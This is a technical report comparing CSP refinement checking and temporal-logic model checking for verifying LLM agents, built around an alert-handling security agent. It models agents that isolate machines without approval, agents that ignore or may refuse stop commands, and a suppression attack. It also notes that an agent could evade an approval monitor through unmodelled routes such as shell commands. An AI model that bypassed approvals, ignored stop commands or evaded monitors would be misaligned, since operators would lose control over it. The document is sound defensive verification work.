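# Refinement checks and temporal-logic model checking for AI agents: which properties each can verify

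## Agents as systems of events, and the two ways of checking them

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property in every situation it can reach, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers have long applied it to circuits, communication protocols and programs with many parts running at once, and researchers have more recently applied it to AI agents. In an AI agent, a large language model selects and orders calls to tools, such as a search engine, a payment service or a command that disconnects a computer from the network. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing what such agents do.

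Verifying an agent requires a specification of what it should do, and there are two established ways to write one. In a refinement check, the specification is a second, usually simpler system, and a computer tests whether every recorded behaviour of the agent is also a behaviour of that system. In temporal-logic model checking, the specification is a formula with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a computer tests whether the agent satisfies it.

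Refinement checks and temporal-logic model checking can verify many of the same properties, but not all. A simple refinement check compares the unmodified system with a specification that does not depend on it. Lowe (2008) showed in *Specification of communicating processes* that such checks cannot, in general, test for "eventually" or "until". Many requirements for agents need these operators, so the choice of method affects what a check can contribute to a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

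### From a language model to a finite model

An agent built around a language model is easier to capture in a finite model than the language model itself, which can produce any text. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that today's agents differ from older software because they generate their course of action at run time, without a designer listing the possible behaviours beforehand. But Foster adds that every real agent stays within its action vocabulary, interfaces, permissions and computing budget. A modeller can therefore list the possible actions even when nobody can predict which of them the language model will select.

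Each action becomes an event, one visible step of the agent or its surroundings, such as a tool call, an approval or a stop command. The modeller decides how much detail an event carries. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and sorts events into five kinds: discovering tools, invoking them, reading resources, sampling from a model and managing the session. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), an event holds the tool's name, its input, its output and the relevant part of its state. More detail allows more precise rules but multiplies the number of cases, so a model meant for exhaustive checking usually discards most of the data and keeps a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has logged in.

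Dantas and colleagues describe a state as a configuration of the agent, including its progress on the task, the contents of its memory, and the tools it has already called. Actions lead from one state to the next. The language model is treated as a "non-deterministic oracle". Wherever it has to make a decision, the finite model contains one transition for each possible choice, and the checker follows them all. This requires no probabilities and no theory of why the language model chooses as it does. If the finite model includes every move the real agent can make, a property that passes the check holds whatever the language model outputs, even if an attacker has planted instructions in an email the agent reads.

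*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds such models automatically. It starts from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against planted instructions, in which a language model writes its whole plan as a short program in restricted Python before any tool runs. CaMeLoT turns each tool call in that program into a state, each "if" into a fork whose two branches later merge, and each loop into an entry, a body and an exit. The translation drops the conditions, so the model always allows a loop either to run again or to exit. This keeps the model finite however often the real loop would run. However, the model also contains runs that the real program could never produce, and the checker will sometimes reject a safe plan because of one of them.

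A programmer can also write the finite model directly. In *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), the programmer writes an agent as an ordinary Python class and marks each tool with the state in which the agent may call it and the states the call can lead to. Sikaroudi's refund agent has five states. It verifies the customer's identity, and the result leads either to "verified" or straight to "denied". From "verified" it can propose a refund, which a human then approves or rejects.

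### The alert agent

The running example comes from a security operations centre, where analysts watch a network for intrusions. Nikolaou and colleagues use a plan from this setting: fetch the alert, check the sender's reputation, scan the attachments, confirm which machine is affected, open a ticket, request approval from the incident response team, isolate the machine, resolve the incident. A trimmed version that also allows for a "no" fits on two lines of CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1978 for describing systems by the events they take part in:

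AGENT = alert → confirm → ticket → ask →
(approve → isolate → resolve → AGENT □ deny → escalate → AGENT)

An arrow means "then". AGENT on the right-hand side means the agent starts again from the top. The box □ separates two alternatives and can be read for now as "or". The agent has eight states: the initial one, in which it waits for an alert, and one after each of the events alert, confirm, ticket, ask, approve, isolate and deny. The events resolve and escalate lead back to the initial state. Nine transitions connect the states, one for each event.

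A trace is a finite sequence of events that a system can perform. For example, ⟨alert, confirm, ticket, ask, deny, escalate⟩ is a trace of AGENT, but ⟨alert, isolate⟩ is not. Every prefix of a trace is also a trace, including the empty sequence.

The example differs from its source, CaMeLoT, in one respect. CaMeLoT describes one rule as "Human approval before strong action", but the rule's formula tests only whether the plan has called the tool that requests approval, so a plan can pass even if the human never grants it. In AGENT, the human's answer is a separate event, so requesting approval is distinct from receiving it.

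We will make the agent more realistic by adding a search event, which it can repeat after the alert while it gathers evidence, and a stop command from a human operator.

### Who makes the choice

CSP has two kinds of "or", and Lowe explains the difference with two vending machines:

VM1 = coin → (tea → VM1 □ coffee → VM1)
VM2 = coin → (tea → VM2 ⊓ coffee → VM2)

After a coin, VM1 offers both drinks and the customer picks one. This is external choice (□), which is made by the machine's environment. VM2 selects one drink internally and offers only that, even if the customer wants the other. This is internal choice (⊓). The two machines have identical traces, because a trace records the coins and drinks but not what else was on offer.

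In AGENT the choice between approve and deny is external, since the incident team makes it. Replacing □ with ⊓ would give an agent that, after asking, settles into a state where it can receive only an approval or only a denial. The traces would stay the same, so comparing them would not reveal the change. The language model's decisions, by contrast, are internal choices. Once the search event exists, the language model, not the incident team, determines whether the agent searches again or goes on to confirm the machine.

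A modeller can hide an event in CSP, which turns it into an internal step that the environment can neither see nor influence. Hiding is useful for retries, internal notes or searches when the requirement concerns only what reaches the network. Hiding an event that can repeat forever may cause divergence, which is endless internal activity with no further visible event.

In CSP, a refusal is an event that a system in a settled state will not take part in. AGENT refuses isolate while it waits for the incident team's answer, because the CSP model has no isolate transition in that state, whatever text the language model produces. An event model would treat a chatbot's reply declining a request as another event, not as a refusal in this sense.

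### Exploring every state

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) gives the classic reason for not simply testing a system rather than checking it, which is that several processes running side by side have too many possible execution sequences to test exhaustively. Even AGENT, which has a single fork, has 2 possible histories after one completed alert and 1,024 after ten, and its histories have no maximum length.

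It has only eight states, however, and what the agent can do next depends on its state alone. A checker can therefore start from the initial state, list every state that one event can reach, then every state that one further event can reach from those, and skip any state it has already found. When it finds no new states, the search has covered histories of every length. A refinement checker does the same with pairs, each made of one state of the specification and one of the system. Cocotec's *Refinement Checking* describes how the tool FDR also stores, for each pair, the pair from which the search reached it. If, in some pair, the system offers an event that the specification does not allow, FDR follows these links back to the start and prints the offending trace. This counterexample is often the most useful output, because it shows a developer how the failure happens.

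The number of states limits what can be checked. Five independent copies of AGENT handling alerts side by side have 8⁵ = 32,768 joint states, and each further copy multiplies that number by eight.

### A specification as a process, or as a formula

In a refinement check, the specification is a process written in the same notation as the system. For the rule that isolation needs approval, this process allows every event except isolate until approve has occurred, and then allows every event. The check, written Spec ⊑ AGENT, succeeds if every behaviour of AGENT is also a behaviour of Spec. The standard tool is FDR, whose current version, Cocotec's *FDR4*, reads models in a dialect of CSP with a small programming language built in. One advantage of refinement, according to Lowe, is that if a component refines its specification, a system containing the component refines the same system with the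 specification in its place. Developers can therefore work step by step and part by part.

Advocates of temporal logic say that formulas are easier to write. The two main logics are LTL (linear temporal logic) and CTL (computation tree logic). LTL describes single runs, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. CTL describes the tree of possible futures from each state, so it can also express that some future of a given kind exists. SPIN is the best-known checker for LTL. CaMeLoT uses CTL and passes its models to nuXmv, which can analyse both finite-state and infinite-state systems, according to FBK's *The nuXmv model checker*. Modelling a system in CSP doesn't rule out temporal logic, since ProB's *Checking CSP Assertions* describes a tool that checks the same CSP model by refinement and against LTL and CTL formulas.

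Refinement can check some properties that LTL cannot express, so it is not always the weaker method. Lowe points out, for example, that LTL cannot express the requirement that every second event be a log entry, with any event allowed in between. This requirement is easy to write as a process that allows any event, then logs, then starts again.

The operators below describe a position in a run. In formulas about events, an event's name is true at the step where the event occurs. Textbooks often write "always" as a box, but this report uses letters because the box also stands for external choice.

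| In words | Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| always p | G p | p holds now and at every later step |
| next p | X p | p holds at the next step |
| eventually p | F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| p until q, strong | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| p until q, weak | p W q | as the strong form, except that q may never come if p holds forever |

CTL puts a second letter in front, either A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". AG p means that p holds in every reachable state, AF p means that p eventually holds on every path, and EF p means that p eventually holds on at least one path. CaMeLoT's rule against rushing, shortened here to AG(scan ⇒ AX ¬isolate), forbids isolation in the step right after a scan of the attachments.

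The weak form of "until", p W q, is easy to confuse with the strong form, p U q, but it also holds if q never happens and p stays true forever. It is therefore equivalent to (p U q) ∨ G p. In Lowe's logic, it can be written with the "release" operator as q R (p ∨ q). CaMeLoT's rule "Confirm host before isolation" uses the strong form, A[¬isolate U confirmed]. A plan that dismisses the alert as a false alarm, confirms nothing and isolates nothing breaks this rule, because the confirmation never comes. If the rule is meant only to enforce the order, the weak form is the right choice.

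### Two senses of "safety"

In everyday use, a safety requirement is anything demanded of an agent to prevent harm. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) use "safety" in this sense when they discuss keeping an agent's actions from causing harm in the world, such as a wrong trade that loses a great deal of money. A few paragraphs later, they use the word for a class of temporal properties, such as the requirement that an agent never executes an investment before another agent has calculated the risk. They also give an example of a liveness property, which is that every user request eventually gets a response.

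This technical usage goes back to Lamport's 1977 paper, in which a safety property states that "something will not happen" and a liveness property that "something must happen". Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do, and noted that rigorous definitions came only after the paper.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the definition of liveness and set it beside one of safety. They treat an execution as an endless sequence of states (one that terminates repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a point of no return:

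σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and β ranges over all endless continuations. Once the bad thing has happened, nothing that follows can repair it. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning α is ever beyond rescue:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite run of an agent can be continued so that it does. Watching an agent for a finite time can therefore never show that it has violated a liveness property, though it can show that it has violated a safety property.

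Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give strong until as an example. The formula ¬isolate U approve combines a safety property (no isolation before approval, which is weak until) with a liveness property (approval eventually comes). They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A requirement can be about safety in the everyday sense without being a safety property in the technical sense, and vice versa. "Every ticket is eventually closed" is a liveness property, though its purpose may be to keep a compromised machine from being forgotten. "The agent never greets a customer twice" is technically a safety property, even though violating it would put no one in danger.

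### Four requirements to follow through

Four requirements on the alert agent bring out what each method can and cannot check:

- Approval: no isolation without approval.
- Stop: the agent always accepts the stop command.
- Closure: every ticket is eventually closed.
- Possibility: after an alert, isolation remains possible.

CaMeLoT handles rules like the approval requirement with a flag that turns true when the relevant tool runs and stays true afterwards. This works for a plan that deals with one alert and ends, but AGENT starts over and handles more alerts, so with a permanent flag, an approval for Monday's alert would cover an isolation on Tuesday. The formula G(alert ⇒ (¬isolate W approve)) therefore requires a new approval after each alert, and ¬isolate W approve must also hold from the start. This is a safety property, and AGENT has it because it can reach isolate only through approve.

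The stop requirement concerns whether the agent is ready to be stopped, even if nobody tries to stop it. A trace with no stop event could come from an agent that nobody tried to stop or from one that nobody could have stopped. Few temporal logics can express this difference, so Lowe added the formula "available a" to his. The eight-state AGENT fails the requirement because it has no stop event.

A ticket counts as closed once the agent has resolved or escalated the incident. Closure is the liveness property that every ticket is eventually closed, written G(ticket ⇒ F(resolve ∨ escalate)). Whether AGENT satisfies it depends on the incident team, because a request that nobody answers leaves the ticket open forever.

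The possibility requirement, that isolation can still follow any alert, needs the branching logic, where it is written AG(alert ⇒ EF isolate). It is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because we cannot tell from a single run which other futures were open. It does not require isolation to happen, since the incident team is entitled to refuse. If the approve branch were deleted from AGENT, the remaining agent would escalate every alert and never isolate anything. It would still satisfy the approval requirement and close its tickets whenever the team answers, and a stop command could be added to every state, so possibility is the only one of the four requirements it would fail.

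## Trace refinement and rules about what an agent may do

The approval requirement is a prohibition: an isolation without an approval must never occur. To check a prohibition, it is enough to compare traces. A system refines a specification in the traces sense if it has no trace that the specification lacks:

Spec ⊑T System means traces(System) ⊆ traces(Spec)

The T stands for traces. The specification is on the left and has the larger set of traces, because it describes everything the system may do rather than what it will do.

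The simplest trace check forbids a set of events outright. Murray, in *On the Limits of Refinement-Testing for Model-Checking CSP*, gives the recipe. If Σ is the set of all visible events and A the set of forbidden ones, a system never performs an event from A exactly when this check succeeds:

CHAOS(Σ − A) ⊑T System

CHAOS(B) is a process that can perform only the events in B, in any order and any number of times, and can stop at any point. If the alert agent must never disable a user account, A contains the single event disable. The check is trivial for AGENT, which has no such event. It becomes useful when the model comes from a long plan that a language model wrote, or when several agents share a set of tools.

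### How the checker works

FDR first compiles both processes into graphs. The nodes are states, and each arrow is labelled with an event or with τ, which marks an internal step. FDR then normalises the specification, rewriting it so that every trace leads to exactly one state.

A specification might have two branches, one allowing alert and then confirm, the other allowing alert and then dismiss. After an alert, the specification could be in either branch. A system that performs alert and then dismiss follows the rules, but a checker that had paired it with the confirm branch would wrongly report an error. *CSP Refinement*, a chapter of an older FDR manual, describes the remedy, which is to normalise the specification so that each of its states is a set of the original states. In this example, the two states after alert become a single state that allows both confirm and dismiss.

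FDR can then search the pairs of specification and system states for an event that the specification does not allow. A visible event moves both the specification and the system, and an internal step moves only the system. *FDR3* (Gibson-Robinson, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) gives the whole procedure in fewer than twenty lines of pseudocode.

FDR visits pairs in order of how many steps they are from the start, so the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one, although Cocotec notes that the length includes internal steps. When FDR runs on several processor cores, two runs of the same check can return different counterexamples of the same length. FDR doesn't look beyond a failing pair, so an error behind another one may appear only after a developer has fixed the first.

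### The approval rule, pair by pair

A specification for the approval rule needs two states:

LOCKED = approve → OPEN □ (any event except approve and isolate) → LOCKED
OPEN = (isolate or alert) → LOCKED □ (any other event) → OPEN

The specification starts in LOCKED, which does not permit the isolate event. An approval moves it to OPEN, and either the next isolation or a new alert returns it to LOCKED.

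This is slightly stricter than the formula G(alert ⇒ (¬isolate W approve)), which lets one approval cover two isolations for the same alert. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett warn that requiring one event to precede another does not guarantee a one-to-one match between them. Since isolation cuts a machine off from the network, one approval per isolation seems the better reading.

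Checking AGENT against LOCKED produces these pairs:

| State of AGENT | State of the specification | What AGENT can do next |
|---|---|---|
| initial | LOCKED | alert |
| after alert | LOCKED | confirm |
| after confirm | LOCKED | ticket |
| after ticket | LOCKED | ask |
| after ask | LOCKED | approve, deny |
| after approve | OPEN | isolate |
| after deny | LOCKED | escalate |
| after isolate | LOCKED | resolve |

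The search reaches eight of the 16 pairs. The events resolve and escalate both lead back to the first row, so the search ends there. AGENT can perform isolate in only one row, where the specification is OPEN, so the check succeeds.

A specification that matched the formula exactly would return to LOCKED only at the next alert. The check would then reach a ninth pair of states, with AGENT back in its initial state and the specification still OPEN, and AGENT would pass that check too.

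Adding the search event gives the agent only two more states, which come from the language model's internal choice between searching again and confirming the machine. Both pair with LOCKED, bringing the total to ten.

Now suppose a developer worries that the incident team may be slow to answer and adds a third branch:

HASTY = alert → confirm → ticket → ask →
(approve → isolate → resolve → HASTY □ deny → escalate → HASTY □ isolate → resolve → HASTY)

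The search goes through the same first five pairs. In the fifth pair, HASTY is waiting for an answer and can perform isolate, but LOCKED has no arrow for it. FDR prints the counterexample ⟨alert, confirm, ticket, ask, isolate⟩, which has no approve between ask and isolate. HASTY would pass the approval rule that Nikolaou and colleagues published, because it requests approval before it isolates the machine.

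### What a check costs

The number of pairs can't exceed the number of states in the normalised specification multiplied by the number of states in the system, so for a given specification, the work of checking grows at most in proportion to the size of the system. Normalisation is the greater risk, because a specification with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states. Murray gives the worst-case complexity of normalisation as exponential.

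As an example of the worst case, suppose an agent may file its final report only if the event exactly ten places earlier was a search. A nondeterministic specification can express this rule with twelve states, because at any search it can branch to a path that allows the report ten events later. A normalised specification is deterministic, so it needs more than a thousand states to record which of the last ten events were searches.

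Specifications like this are rare. According to *CSP Refinement*, normalisation makes most real specifications smaller, often much smaller. Normalisation is a problem if the specification contains a copy of the system, because FDR then has to normalise the system as well, and the check can become exponential in the system's size. This is a practical reason to prefer simple refinement checks.

When the specification is small, the size of the system limits what can be checked. The largest check that Gibson-Robinson and colleagues report had almost 20 billion states and took a little over seven hours on a 16-core server, with about 300 gigabytes of storage. SPIN and two other checkers were up to three times faster on problems that fitted into memory, but they used up to four times as much memory, and none could finish the largest problem. Eleven independent copies of AGENT have 8.6 billion joint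 states, which is within that range, but a twelfth copy raises the total to 69 billion, which exceeds it.

If the copies don't interact and the rule concerns each alert separately, checking one copy is enough. If components do interact, FDR can compress them before combining them. *Hierarchical compression for model-checking CSP* (Roscoe, Gardiner and colleagues, 1995) reports that compression made it possible to check some exponentially larger systems.

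Another approach is to start with a coarse version of the system and add detail only when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. *Recent Developments in FDR* (Armstrong, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2012) reports results for this method on a standard scheduling example. With 30 components, the method took 0.16 seconds, while FDR without compression had not finished after half an hour. With 200 components, the method took 40 seconds. The speedup depends heavily on the structure of the system, so these results don't predict how long it would take to check a model of an agent.

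### Which rules take this form

Murray proved that, for finite behaviour, refinement checks with a specification independent of the system can express exactly the safety properties. For traces, this is because the specification's traces are all the finite sequences that contain no violation. FDR also requires the specification to have finitely many states, which rules out some safety properties. For example, "isolations never outnumber approvals" needs an unbounded counter, so a modeller has to cap the number of unused approvals at, say, ten.

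Most rules that people write are much simpler. Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including hardware, avionics and databases, and found that 92% were instances of a few patterns. Those that reduce to trace checks need very small specifications:

| Pattern | Rule for the alert agent | What the specification keeps track of | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | never disable an account | nothing | 1 |
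| Allowlist | perform only the listed events | nothing | 1 |
| Data label | never block an address taken from untrusted text | nothing, as the event carries the label | 1 |
| Precedence | no isolation before a machine has been confirmed | whether confirm has occurred | 2 |
| Absence after an event | no isolation after a stop command | whether stop has occurred | 2 |
| Next-step prohibition | no isolation right after a scan | whether the last event was a scan | 2 |
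| Weak until | after each alert, no isolation until approval | whether an approval is in force | 2 |
| Upper limit | at most three searches per alert | the number of searches so far | 4 |

An allowlist is equivalent to an absence rule that forbids everything not on the list. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies an allowlist to capabilities, such as permission to use the network. Its check collects every capability that appears in a session's trace, including those in calls that the runtime blocked, so an attempt to use a capability outside the list counts as a violation even if it is blocked.

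CSP events can have several parts, so an event can carry a data label, as in block.trusted and block.tainted. The rule then forbids block.tainted, and the hard part is assigning the labels correctly. Nikolaou and colleagues track where each value in a plan comes from and give a derived value the least trusted label among its inputs. If they cannot tell from the plan whether a value is trustworthy, they treat it as tainted. They could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for four groups of test tasks. The other six depended on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

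The weak "until" needs care, because notation varies. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, uses a plain U for the weak form, but most current tools use it for the strong one. Dwyer and colleagues express precedence with the strong form and add a condition:

F isolate ⇒ (¬isolate U approve)

If isolation never happens, the condition is false and the formula holds, so the formula is equivalent to ¬isolate W approve. It is a safety property even though it contains both "eventually" and a strong "until". Whether a trace check is enough therefore depends on what a formula means, not just on which operators it contains.

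A limit on how many times an event may occur can be much shorter to write as a process than as a formula. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors. The rule takes five nested "until" operators in LTL, but it can be written as a process that is a counter with a handful of states.

Nikolaou and colleagues use a language model to extract requirements from a user's prompt. The model must choose from ten fixed forms, which ordinary code then translates into CTL. Five are prohibitions that a trace check can handle, and it can also handle a sixth, "until", if the weak form is intended. The other four require that something happen or stay possible, which a trace check cannot establish.

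### A rule that LTL cannot express

A specification with only two states can express the rule that every second event must be a log entry, but no LTL formula can. A formula that requires log entries and other events to alternate is too strict, because the rule also allows a run that consists only of log entries.

Wolper proved that all other attempts fail too. The proof uses runs in which every event but one is a log entry. A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such runs with more than n log entries before the exception. Moving the exception in one of these runs one place later takes it from a position where the rule requires a log entry to one where any event is allowed, or the reverse. This changes whether the run satisfies the rule but not whether it satisfies the formula, so the formula can't express the rule. The same argument works for rules about every third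 event, every fourth and so on.

In practice, this gap is rarely a reason to choose FDR over SPIN. Wolper shows that a formula can express the rule if it can refer to a flag that switches at every step, since it can then require a log entry whenever the flag is on. A modeller can add such a flag to the model of the agent and check the rule with an ordinary LTL tool.

### The agent that does nothing

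STOP is the CSP process that never performs any event. Its only trace is the empty sequence, which every process has, so STOP refines every specification in the traces sense. *CSP Refinement* notes that STOP "satisfies any safety specification". An agent that ignores every alert passes the approval check and every other check in the table of patterns.

Removing behaviour from a system can never make it fail a trace check. An agent that crashes after opening a ticket passes, and so does one that never asks for approval. This is harmless if the check is meant only to rule out bad actions, but it is a problem if someone takes passed checks as evidence that the agent works.

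Nikolaou and colleagues describe a "suppression attack", in which an attacker keeps the agent from ever isolating a compromised machine. In one of their tests, the plan assumed that the alert was a false alarm. No prohibition catches the attack, because the agent does nothing forbidden. They caught it with a separate rule that the agent must eventually isolate the machine.

Their benchmark results also show that a permitted plan can still fail. On 97 ordinary tasks without any attack, 22 plans satisfied the security policies of both CaMeL and CaMeLoT but did not do what the user had asked. They attribute these failures to the small planning model they used (Claude Haiku 4.5) and expect a stronger one to do better, but the policies would have permitted the same plans from any model.

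Developers can guard against the crudest cases, such as STOP, by reversing the refinement check. They make AGENT the specification and check against it a process that performs alert, confirm, ticket, ask, approve, isolate and resolve once and then stops. The check succeeds only if AGENT can perform that whole sequence, which STOP cannot. This is no longer a simple refinement check, because the agent is now the specification and FDR has to normalise it. Success also shows only that the agent can perform the sequence, not that it will do so when an alert arrives.

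### The same rules at run time

A program that watches the agent and halts it before a violation can enforce the same class of rules. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor sees a single run, so the policy must be one that each run satisfies or violates on its own. If a run has violated the policy so far but might still recover, the monitor has to stop it, because the agent might halt before recovering. The monitor can also only reject a run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

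Schneider describes the monitor as an automaton that takes a transition with each step of the system. In one example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for "no file read yet" and another for "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. A normalised trace specification has the same form, so LOCKED and OPEN can serve as a monitor without change. Before each tool call, the monitor checks for a matching transition and halts the agent if there is none.

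This monitor would stop HASTY just before the unapproved isolation. The machine would stay on the network, as the rule requires, but the ticket would also stay open. Schneider's example of a paid service has the same weakness. Once a customer has paid, the monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything except serve that customer, but it can't prevent the provider from stopping altogether.

The monitor also detects the fault late, after the agent has investigated the alert and opened a ticket, whereas a check before deployment finds it without running the agent. But the monitor observes the real agent, so it doesn't depend on a finite model that might omit something.

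A monitor can't enforce every safety property in this way. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation shows after a finite time, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, halting the system prevents the violation. Later work showed that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties beyond safety.

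Several recent systems apply temporal rules to agents' tool calls as they happen or to recorded traces. Examples include *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, *AgentLTL* (2026) and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). The last of these excludes rules that depend on the meaning of free text, such as whether a reply is insulting. A trace check cannot handle such rules either unless something else has already labelled the text.

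Both the monitor and the trace check depend on a complete list of events. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the rule holds only if the event called Send covers them all. The alert agent might be able to cut a machine off by changing a firewall rule or running a shell command. If the model records only calls to the official tool as isolate events, the agent can pass the approval check and still disconnect a machine without approval.

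## Refusals, deadlock and divergence: what an agent must stay able to do

The stop requirement is that the agent always accepts the stop command. No trace check can establish this, because an agent that never accepts a stop just has fewer traces. To check what an agent must stay able to do, we need to record the events it does not offer as well as those it performs.

### Stable failures

CSP records refusals only in stable states. A state is stable if no internal step can leave it, so nothing changes until a visible event occurs. In a stable state, a system refuses a set of events X if it offers none of them. A stable failure is a pair (s, X), meaning that the system can perform the trace s, reach a stable state, and then refuse everything in X. Correct systems have failures too, because the term doesn't imply a fault.

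After ⟨alert, confirm, ticket, ask⟩, for example, AGENT offers only approve and deny, so it can refuse {isolate}, {isolate, resolve} and any other set that contains neither.

Lowe's two vending machines have the same traces but different failures. After a coin, VM1 can refuse neither tea nor coffee. VM2 selects one drink internally, so it has the failures (⟨coin⟩, {tea}) and (⟨coin⟩, {coffee}). It does not have (⟨coin⟩, {tea, coffee}), because it always offers one of the two.

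Laveaux, Groote and Willemse (2019), in *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking*, define refinement in this model by two conditions:

Spec ⊑F System means failures(System) ⊆ failures(Spec) and traces(System) ⊆ traces(Spec)

Lowe leaves out the condition on traces. This makes no difference for a system that always settles, since each of its traces appears in some failure.

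VM2 fails the check when VM1 is the specification, because VM2 can refuse tea after a coin and VM1 cannot. VM1 passes when VM2 is the specification. An internal choice in a specification therefore lets the developer build a system that offers either option or both, whereas an external choice requires the system to offer both.

FDR searches the same pairs of states as in a trace check, but also compares refusals whenever the system's state is stable. *CSP Refinement* explains that FDR only has to compare the largest sets of refused events, because a system that can refuse a set can also refuse every subset of it. The counterexample is either a trace that the specification does not allow, or a trace and a set of events that the system should not have refused after it.

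### Deadlock

A system is deadlocked if it has settled in a state where it refuses every event. The specification for deadlock freedom is a single line, in which x ranges over all visible events:

DF = ⊓ₓ x → DF

DF picks any one event, offers it and starts again. After any trace, DF can refuse any set of events except the full set, so DF ⊑F System holds exactly when the system never deadlocks.

AGENT passes, but deadlock often appears only when components run together. Here is a model of the incident team:

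TEAM = ask → (approve → TEAM ⊓ deny → TEAM)

AGENT and TEAM run in parallel and perform ask, approve and deny jointly. The team chooses its answer internally, but AGENT offers both approve and deny, so the work can continue either way. If ⊓ replaces the □ in AGENT, the agent may be ready only for a denial when the team has decided to approve, and then neither event can happen. FDR reports the trace ⟨alert, confirm, ticket, ask⟩ followed by a refusal of every event, even though the agent and the team would each pass the deadlock check on their own.

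The result also depends on what the model of the team allows. If the team can fail to answer, even the original AGENT deadlocks after ask. The developer then has to add a way for the agent to proceed without an answer, such as a timeout that leads to escalate. HASTY could also proceed without an answer, but it went on to isolate.

Deadlock freedom guarantees only that some event is always possible, so even an agent that searches forever is deadlock-free. The University of Oxford's *FDR Manual* (2020) describes a more specific assertion, which checks that a process cannot refuse to perform a given trace. This is stronger than the reversed trace check from the previous section, which shows only that the agent can perform the sequence. AGENT passes for the sequence from alert through approve to resolve. The version with a search event fails because the language model may select a search when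 the sequence requires confirm. The manual recommends the assertion for simple unit tests rather than as a specification.

### The stop command

The evidence-gathering part of the alert agent is enough to show how the stop requirement works. It needs only two events, search and stop. (The event stop, in lower case, is the operator's command, while STOP is the process that does nothing.)

ATTENTIVE = search → ATTENTIVE □ stop → HALTED
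SELECTIVE = (search → SELECTIVE □ stop → HALTED) ⊓ search → SELECTIVE
HALTED = stop → HALTED

ATTENTIVE offers stop before every search. SELECTIVE chooses internally, before each search, whether to offer stop as well as the search. HALTED accepts only further stop commands, so pressing the button twice does no harm.

Both agents have the same traces, any number of searches followed by any number of stops, so no trace specification can distinguish them. Testing may not distinguish them either, since SELECTIVE might happen to accept every stop command a tester sends.

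A developer can build SELECTIVE by accident. If the operator's command reaches the agent as text in the language model's prompt, the language model's output determines whether the agent halts, and the finite model has to represent this as an internal choice. ATTENTIVE models an agent whose ordinary code checks for the command before each tool call.

The refusals do differ. Before a stop, ATTENTIVE can refuse neither event. SELECTIVE has the failure (⟨⟩, {stop}), and the same refusal can follow any number of searches. The specification has to rule out such refusals and allow everything else. Lowe's method for translating formulas gives this process for "stop is always available":

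READY = (STOP ⊓ (⊓ₓ x → READY)) □ stop → READY

The part after the box always offers stop, and the part before it lets the system offer any other events or none. READY can perform every trace, and after each one it can refuse any set that does not contain stop.

To check ATTENTIVE against READY, FDR examines two pairs of states. The check succeeds because ATTENTIVE refuses nothing in its initial state and only search in HALTED. SELECTIVE fails because it has a state in which it offers only search. Its largest refusal there is {stop}, which READY does not allow, so FDR reports the empty trace with that refusal as the counterexample.

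Requiring the agent to be deterministic, which FDR can also check, would rule out SELECTIVE, because SELECTIVE can both accept and refuse stop after the same trace. But it would also rule out any agent whose language model chooses between searching again and confirming the machine.

### Accepting, issuing and obeying a stop

READY requires only that the agent accept a stop. It doesn't require anyone to issue one, or the agent to do anything differently afterwards. The following agent passes the check:

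IGNORES = search → IGNORES □ stop → IGNORES

IGNORES accepts every stop command and carries on searching. To exclude it, we need a rule that no search follows a stop, which is a prohibition that a trace check can handle. SELECTIVE passes that trace check, because it halts whenever it does accept a stop. The two requirements are therefore independent, and an agent can meet either one without the other. A single specification can demand both:

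OBEYS = (STOP ⊓ (⊓ₓ x → OBEYS)) □ stop → HALTED

Here x ranges over every event except stop. ATTENTIVE passes. SELECTIVE fails because it can refuse stop, and IGNORES fails because it has the trace ⟨stop, search⟩.

Checking the agent alone cannot show that an operator will notice a problem and issue a stop.

Even ATTENTIVE may perform another search after the operator has decided to stop it, because the model does not determine which event comes first when both search and stop are possible. Lowe's definition of availability allows for this, since an available event would happen if the environment attempted it, but another event may happen instead.

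FDR4 has a priority operator that can settle this. *Translating between models of concurrency* (Mestel and Roscoe, 2019) explains that the operator blocks an event whenever one of higher priority is available. If stop has priority over every tool call, it comes next as soon as the person operating the agent issues it. The model must then include that person, because otherwise stop would always be available and the agent would never search. Using priority also assumes that the real program checks for a stop command before each call. Priority does not help with SELECTIVE, which can still perform a search from a state that doesn't offer stop.

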